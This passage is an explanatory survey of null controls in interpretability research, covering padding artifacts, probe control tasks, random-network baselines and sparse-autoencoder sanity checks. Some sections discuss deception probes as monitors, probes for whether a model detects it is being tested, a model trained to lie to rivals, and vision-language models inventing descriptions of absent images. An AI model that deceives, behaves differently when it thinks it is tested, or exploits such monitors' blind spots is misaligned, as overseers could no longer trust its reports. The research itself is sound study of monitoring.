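In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used a blank input to explain why a traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the light had shifted slightly. They gave the detector an image of zeros and averaged the activations in each layer. Lines appeared along the borders in early layers and moved inwards in later ones. The detector correctly classified the whole image as background, but its scores for "traffic light" were far lower in a band near the top than elsewhere.

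They then tested real scenes. A light inside this band scored 7%, well below the cutoff for detection, and moving the scene up or down made the light detectable again. Replacing the zeros with copies of the values at the edge (symmetric padding) removed the blind spot.

The lines differed between the four sides because the padding was uneven. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time. On a row of four values with a zero at each end, a filter of width three starts at the first and third positions and never reaches the zero on the right. On a row of five, it reaches both zeros. The usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels causes this problem in several popular classifiers. Retraining five of them at 225 by 225, with no extra image content, raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

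Alsallakh and colleagues could not use a blank image to check the repair, because symmetric padding around a uniform image only adds more of the same value. Every layer then stays uniform, whether or not the network treats ordinary images unevenly. They therefore averaged the activations over 30 random images.

The colour of a blank background can also determine a test's result. Lin and colleagues re-examined a test in which a network had to classify whether a red square lay to the left or right of a green one. In training, both squares were in the upper half of the image for one answer and in the lower half for the other. The test images swapped the halves, so a network that had learned position instead of the relation between the squares would get nearly everything wrong. A network that padded images with a wide border of zeros scored 89.24% on a black background, which seemed to show that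 it did not rely on position, but it scored 4.77% on grey. Black pixels have the value zero, so the padding matched the black background and made the edge of the image hard to detect.

This objection does not affect the probe of Islam and colleagues, which detected position in black, white and noise images. But it is another reason to compare several blank images, because black, the natural choice for an empty image, is the only colour that matches the padding.

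### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that predicts grammar has no obvious blank sentence to test it on, so researchers change the labels instead. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the early language model ELMo. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode grammar, or that the probe identifies each word and has memorised its usual tag.

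Hewitt and Liang's control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, and the word has that tag wherever it appears. If "dog" is assigned tag 12, every "dog" in the training and test sentences has tag 12. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

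| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the arbitrary one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar, because it can learn almost any tag for a familiar word. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer's small lead may come partly from words being easier to identify there.

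Critics object that the lack of grammar isn't the only difference between the control task and the real one. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it has only one tag in the control task. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the control may be too unlike natural language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can solve the control task. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations that identify each word already contain the information needed to look up its random tag, so success doesn't depend on the probe alone.

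*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure: the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels take fewer bits when they follow a rule that is easy to learn from the activations than when they are arbitrary. With this measure, researchers do not have to tune the size of the probe to get a meaningful result.

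A control task can also target a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other relation between activations and labels. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.263 AUROC on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

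### A sentiment probe on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a control that uses BERT with random weights but keeps the real labels. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each of 300 film reviews and trained a probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probe performed better than chance, and several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated significantly with the label.

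A random network can do this because it still processes different words differently. The word "terrible" starts from the same random vector in every review, so an average over the review retains traces of its words. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which traces go with bad reviews.

The follow-up experiment used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with 20 copies whose weights were random. The test counts how many copies do at least as well as the trained network:

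*p* = (1 + number of random copies that match or beat it) / (number of copies + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network must beat every copy to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every layer of the trained BERT showed a large effect for sentiment compared with random guessing. No layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers trended upwards. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than against random guessing. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a test with so few copies could miss a modest improvement, and a probe on averaged activations may be a poor way to find it.

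The choice of which layers to randomise also matters. In another experiment, the same team probed a small language model for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept its trained word vectors, which already contained some geography, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did better than this stricter control, so those layers had added geographic information beyond what the word vectors contained.

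### A truth probe that found a banana

The controls so far change the labels or the network. Researchers can also add something irrelevant to the prompt and check whether the probe's predictions track it. This is especially useful for unsupervised probes, because they learn without labels that specify what they should find.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an unsupervised method meant to find what a language model takes to be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, *x*⁺ ending in "yes" and *x*⁻ ending in "no", and trains a probe *p* to minimise

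[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can make both terms of the formula zero. Let *h* be such a property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. When *h* is 1, the first term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the second is min(1, 0)² = 0. When *h* is 0, both are also zero. Truth therefore scores no better than an irrelevant property, such as whether the question mentions a fruit. Which property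 the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

To test this, the researchers asked the language model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes predicted sentiment well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) on the altered ones. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and two simpler unsupervised methods also separated them well. Sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominent than the added word.

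Real datasets don't end their questions with "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried more realistic distractions. When the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion on each case. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still predicted her implied opinion on the affected examples. Alice's opinion is a harder problem for truth probes than an irrelevant word, because a character's beliefs can look much like the model's knowledge.

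### Probes for evaluation awareness

Prompt format creates a similar problem for research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks and often have multiple-choice options, while prompts from real use are usually informal. A probe trained to separate the two could detect only the difference in format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from format with four sets of prompts. One set contained real user requests that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled each set as an evaluation.

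| Prompts | Standard probe (%) | Probe trained on all four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test questions | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and its output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Devbunova matched the two sets for length, so length does not explain this. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the probe's output.

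Training the probe on all four sets cut false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%. This shows that the probe can use some signal other than benchmark format, but that signal may not be evaluation awareness. The conversational test questions all came from one dataset of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Prompts from a new source would be a stronger test.

The wording around a task can determine what a probe finds, even when the task text stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a common type of probe: a direction in activation space, computed by subtracting the average activation on prompts announcing real use from the average on prompts announcing an evaluation. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside them. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings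 on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

The choice of framing also changed the conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size was +0.94 with one framing of real use and −0.82 with another, with the same evaluation framing. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies, each using one framing, had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within this range. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine framings, and possibly many more if the models differ less than the published scores suggest.

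Noël also built a direction that should contain no information about evaluation. One of the published probes averages the differences *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ between paired prompts. The control gives each difference a random sign:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where each *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1

Anything the differences have in common now tends to cancel out. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. They score this high partly because the score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in the best layer, so every direction gets many chances and none can score below zero. The test prompts were also easy to tell apart. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.993.

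Some published claims failed, but one study's correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted the score expected from picking the best layer. Noël did not apply the random-sign control to this result, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, included a random-direction control. Their probes separated tests from conversations better than the random direction did, with AUROCs above 0.7 in the best layer of all six models. However, this control cannot rule out Devbunova's explanation, because the test prompts came from a benchmark and the conversations from real users, so a probe that detected format would also beat a random direction.

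### Setting the zero point of a deception probe

Deception probes show the same dependence on wording. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On one dataset, where models face pressure to contradict facts they know, probes trained with the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. Using instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

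Developers of a monitoring system also need to know how the probe scores ordinary conversations. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions learns a boundary between those two groups, and a request for a soup recipe belongs to neither. Running the probe on neutral conversations, in which deception plays no part, gives a baseline. If the average neutral score is 1.5, a reply that scores 2 is only 0.5 above normal, although it would look clearly deceptive when measured from zero. Developers can also use the neutral scores to choose a threshold. If 10 out of 1,000 neutral conversations score above 3, a threshold of 3 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on conversations of that kind.

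The AUROC can't reveal a misplaced zero point, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 1.5 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but could make a monitor with a fixed threshold flag most of its ordinary traffic.

Natarajan and colleagues point to earlier findings that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. If the neutral conversations contain only factual questions, they will not reveal this bias, and the threshold will be too low for a user writing a novel. A useful set would include stories, games and other honest conversations in which the model writes things that are not literally true.

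Researchers can use neutral conversations to set a probe's threshold, but not to determine what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either.

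A version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to lie to every rival. A truth probe trained only on its ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, ranking almost every pair of cases backwards, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the two labels. It does show that the true bit was still readable, so a score far below chance is not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

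### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A model may use information even if a blank image or a random network contains it too. The random BERT, for example, retained traces of the words in a review, and any model that judges reviews well needs those words. A null control can show that training or image content was not necessary for a probe's success, but not what the network does with the information.

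To settle that, researchers have to change the information inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes. Amnesic probing, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among attempts to reduce false discoveries, does this by removing from the activations the information a probe uses to predict a property. If the model uses that property, its output should change more than when researchers remove the same number of random directions.

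There is good evidence that image networks use position information. The traffic-light detector missed lights in the band that the blank image had revealed, and found them again when the researchers moved the scene or changed the padding. Islam and colleagues trained VGG from scratch to find the most eye-catching region of a photograph. On one dataset, its score on a measure that combines missed regions and false alarms was 0.78 with padding and 0.36 without. This result is weaker evidence, because removing the padding also reduces how much pixels near the edge contribute to the output.

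The evidence on evaluation awareness is mixed. Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of four models. This shifted the awareness of being tested shown in the models' text by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction can influence what a model writes. But without this intervention, the probe's score correlated at less than 0.19 with the awareness shown in the text, and in four of the six models it did no better than a random direction. Adding a large vector may also create a state that ordinary prompts never produce. Replacing the probed component with its value on another real prompt would be a closer test of normal use.

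As with any ablation, an unchanged output after such an edit would be weaker evidence than a changed one, because later layers may restore the erased information. Position in a convolutional network is an extreme case, because zero padding can restore it in the very next layer.

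## Dictionary features tested against null inputs and random dictionaries

A dictionary feature gets its label from the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs cannot show whether the feature is also active on a blank image or at the start of every text, or whether a dictionary made partly of random numbers would have produced equally convincing labels.

A sparse autoencoder makes two calculations:

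**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The encoder, in the top line, turns an activation **x** into feature coefficients **f**. The function σ sets most of these coefficients to zero. The decoder adds up the feature directions, which are the columns of W_dec, to approximate **x** as **x̂**. In the standard design, training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁, which penalises poor approximations and large coefficients.

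### Where an artifact can enter

The bias may be one source of the "dog" feature's response to a grey image. The feature's coefficient is **w**·**x** + *b* if that is positive, and zero otherwise. A grey image still produces some activation **x**, because each layer of the network adds its own constants. In an invented example, **w**·**x** is 0.9 for the grey image and *b* is −0.2, which gives the coefficient of 0.7 from the toy case. A bias of −1 would have set the coefficient on grey to zero, but it would also have removed the response to the average dog photograph, for which **w**·**x** is only 1.0.

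Some dictionaries replace the penalty on large coefficients with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest coefficients for every input. With *k* = 32, a blank image normally gets 32 active features, as many as a photo of a crowded street, so such a dictionary, like a probe, has no output for "nothing is present".

In language models, the first token is a larger problem, because its activation is often enormous. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so many combinations of features can reproduce this direction equally well, and two training runs use different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart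 in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The same direction inflates the usual quality score, the share of variance that the dictionary explains. If a share *w* of the variance lies along one direction and the dictionary reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained.

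Some researchers leave out the first token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) does so because that position "attends to nothing but itself". Leaving it out reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Delisle and Tan instead removed the direction before training and added it back to the dictionary's output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

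### A null-input test for one feature

A researcher can test a feature on null inputs by measuring how often and how strongly it activates. The firing rate is the share of positions (tokens or image patches) where the feature's coefficient is above zero. The mean coefficient, often called the mean activation, is the average over all positions, including the zeros. Suppose the "dog" feature belongs to a model that reads both images and text. The numbers in this table are invented.

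| Input | Firing rate (%) | Mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photographs and texts about dogs | 90 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary images and texts without dogs | 2 | 0.01 |
| Blank images in several colours | 85 | 0.60 |
| Unmasked padding | 4 | 0.02 |
| Start token alone | 0 | 0.00 |
| Random token strings | 3 | 0.02 |

The dog inputs are a positive control. The inputs without dogs give the feature's false positive rate, and its activation rate on null inputs should not be much higher. This feature passes on text but fails on blank images. Ordinary images without dogs rarely activate it, so it is not active all the time. It may respond to smooth backgrounds, which would make its label incomplete, or the blank images may be off-distribution. Testing it on photographs with large areas of plain sky or wall would help distinguish these explanations.

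The start token alone always produces the same activation, so a feature's firing rate on it can only be 0 or 100%. Random strings have a different weakness, because some will contain the token "dog", and a feature for that word should then be active. Researchers could remove such strings or count them separately.

No published study appears to have systematically tested dictionary features on blank images, padding or empty prompts. In the closest experiment, reported in *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 each token in its vocabulary on its own, preceded only by the start token. These prompts provide no context, so they are null inputs for any feature whose label describes context. In a widely used dictionary for the model's eighth layer, 76% of the features were active on at least one single token. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in such dictionaries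 mostly reconstruct common single tokens.

They attribute this to the training data. A few tokens and short phrases occur millions of times more often than others, and the last few tokens largely determine the activation even in deep layers. A dictionary can therefore reduce its error most cheaply by memorising frequent tokens. Their remedy adds a learned vector L(*t*) for each token *t*:

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec + L(*t*)

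L(*t*) starts as the activation for token *t* after only the start token, so this nearly empty prompt serves as a reference point and the features only need to represent what context adds. In dictionaries trained this way, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token. The researchers also rated 20 features per dictionary for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and the average for TopK dictionaries rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample was small, but the change is in the expected direction.

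A feature can also pass a test on empty inputs and still respond to superficial cues. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. In the combination with the 45% result, 23 of the 100 features responded strongly.

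For 248 of the remaining features, another language model searched for ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. It found counterexamples for all 248. This test was strict, because a feature that tracks reasoning well but imperfectly would also fail. Even so, most of these features did not justify the label "reasoning".

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

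The random-weights control tests how much of a dictionary's apparent success depends on anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each dictionary, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features from text that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in a passage had activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC.

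| Version | Network weights | Word vectors | Explanation scores at 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance | Random, likewise | Similar to trained |
| Partly re-randomised | Random, likewise | Learned | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values | Similar to trained |
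| Noise control | Learned | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Near chance |

The noise control runs the trained network as usual on a null input, which does not depend on the text. Scores fell to near chance, so the scoring procedure does not give high scores to explanations of just anything. Re-randomised networks also scored high, so a high score does not require learned computation, though in the smallest models random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

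A random network can produce explainable features for the same reason that the random BERT supported a sentiment probe. Each word produces a recognisable pattern, to which a dictionary can assign a feature. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent broader ideas. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, a difference that did not show up in the explanation scores.

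Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why sparse features appear without training. Language may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may themselves make data look sparser. Toy experiments gave some support to both. The researchers conclude that average explanation scores cannot show that dictionaries capture what trained models learn, but they do not conclude that dictionaries fail to capture it. They also note that in an earlier study of chess models, dictionaries for trained networks found much more meaningful structure than those for random ones.

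Comparing features directly separates trained models from randomised ones more clearly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched features between the two kinds of model. Only about 1% of the pairs remained after filtering, and the relations between features were not notably similar. Two dictionaries can therefore get similar explanation scores while containing very different features.

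### Random parts inside the dictionary

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats this and randomising the model as controls for different sources of apparent interpretability. The first tests whether the dictionary's training mattered, and the second whether the model's did.

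Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial data whose true directions were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of dictionary, each with 3,200 features, and checked how many of the true directions each one recovered.

When all directions were equally common, three kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The TopK dictionary recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far rarer than others, all four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. A rare direction contributes little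 to the total error, so a dictionary can miss it and still explain most of the variance.

For real activations, the researchers used Gemma 2 2B and compared fully trained dictionaries with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each feature is active and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation threshold and what each feature contributes to the reconstruction.
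- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The feature directions start out random and can move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they began.

To measure interpretability, one language model labels each feature and another predicts from the label which passages activate it. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a programming language. Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another to change one fact while preserving others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

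In the headline results, the baselines scored close to the trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives averages over three training runs for one of the designs, BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
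|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The soft-frozen version also nearly matched the trained dictionary on interpretability, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. Across the models and layers tested, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on variance explained.

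The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because training can still change each feature considerably. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces this maximum to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, so much of the performance remains when the directions stay closer to their random starts.

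A random dictionary can do worse than an SAE on a more specific test. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies dictionaries to clinical-trial protocols, compares an SAE with random directions and individual neurons. About half of random directions have a positive value on any token, since a random direction is as likely to point towards an activation as away from it. Even when only the largest values were kept, random directions and neurons were active on almost any text. On passages written for a different feature's label, they still scored 36 to 66%, compared with 2 to 4% for the SAE.

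### Empty dictionaries or weak metrics

A random baseline can match a trained dictionary because the dictionary learned little or because the metric cannot distinguish the two. Causal editing is a clear example of a weak metric in Korznikov and colleagues' results. One frozen decoder for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on sparse probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. An edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5 even without useful features.

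On Gemma, the frozen decoder scores 0.554, and its gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained dictionary's. The soft-frozen decoder achieves the full gain, so directions that can move only partway from their random initialization are enough for this test, but fully random ones are not.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found similar weaknesses by tracking scores during training. At one setting, two measures of how precisely a dictionary isolates concepts worsened with training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. The study also compared four closely related designs over three training runs. Single-feature sparse probing ranked a different design first in each run, as did the part of the causal editing score that measures whether the chosen fact changed. These metrics are too noisy to detect small differences between dictionaries.

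Weak metrics do not explain the synthetic results, because Korznikov and colleagues compared the features with the true directions. But there is evidence that trained dictionaries for real models are not arbitrary. In the models that Delisle and Tan found most affected by massive activations, 47 to 63% of all features recurred in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in spaces of this size would almost never be so similar. The data and the model therefore constrain the features, though recurrence doesn't validate their labels.

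### Dense features

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that dense features, which are active on 10 to 50% of all tokens, come from the model's activations in Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers had suspected that they were by-products of dictionary training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of one dictionary's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary contained almost no dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features instead, dense features appeared again.

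Many dense features form pairs that point in opposite directions. Coefficients cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be above or below its usual value. If the quantity is rarely near that value, one or the other will be active on most tokens.

Several of these features have identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others promote words that start with a particular letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such feature affected most, 98 began with R. One pair of features appears to regulate the model's confidence, since removing the pair changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen features did.

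A position feature may well fail a null-input test, because padding and random strings have positions too. If the feature was labeled "legal language", the failure shows that the label is wrong, and the researcher should look for a better one before discarding the feature. The removal experiment shows that dense directions exist in the model, but a random network might also have some, so only tests such as the one on confidence show that the model uses them.

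### Knockoffs

A large dictionary also creates the multiple-comparisons problem seen in the salmon study. At a threshold of 0.001, about 32 of 32,000 features would appear linked with sentiment by chance, even if none were. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged, and the copies must carry no information about the label beyond what the originals carry.

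Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the real features and their knockoffs together, then compared the weights β that each received:

*W* = |β(feature)| − |β(knockoff)|

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy. *W* is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

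(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

For example, if 50 features have *W* above 0.2 and 4 have *W* below −0.2, the estimate is (1 + 4)/50 = 10%. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features.

Enkhbayar applied the method to film reviews and the 512 features with the highest mean coefficients in one layer of Pythia 70M. With *q* = 0.1, it selected 129 features, of which no more than about 13 should be false on average. That guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distribution with a bell-shaped one, although SAE coefficients are never negative and are usually zero, so the true error rate could be higher.

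Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish that. A feature may contain information about sentiment and still fail because another feature contains the same information, or because 4,096 reviews were too few to detect a small effect. Knockoffs protect against chance findings, but passing doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it. A feature of a random transformer could pass if it responded to "terrible", because that word predicts the label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a related test in which the selection rule rejected all 16 null features, but ablation supported only 45% of the features the rule accepted.

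## Verbal explanations given without the evidence they describe

Some tools explain an image or an activation in full sentences. Researchers can test them by withholding that input and asking for an explanation anyway. The tool should decline, so a fluent description is an artifact.

### Answers about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this control on vision-language models, which take text and images as input. They wrote 200 questions about images, covering subjects from chest X-rays to number plates, and gave them to the models without the images. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average.

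The descriptions were detailed and contradicted one another. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models then produced them 90 to 100% of the time.

Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying an image. The model named illnesses far more often than it reported a normal result. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the test measured the combined effect of a misleading prompt and a missing image. The same combination could occur in practice if an upload fails but the software still tells the model that a file is attached.

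A mirage can also contain the right answer. To measure how often, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a benchmark on microscope images, without seeing the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score was 43.8/61.5, or 71%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

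This score does not correct for guessing. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing gives 20%, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score to 23.8/41.5, or 57%. The correction matters more for yes/no questions, where a model with 70% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random whenever the image was missing.

Even so, the models did much better than chance, so the text of the questions must contain clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A question without its image therefore contains no visual evidence, but its text can still help a model trained on similar questions predict the answer.

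### How the wording of the control changed its result

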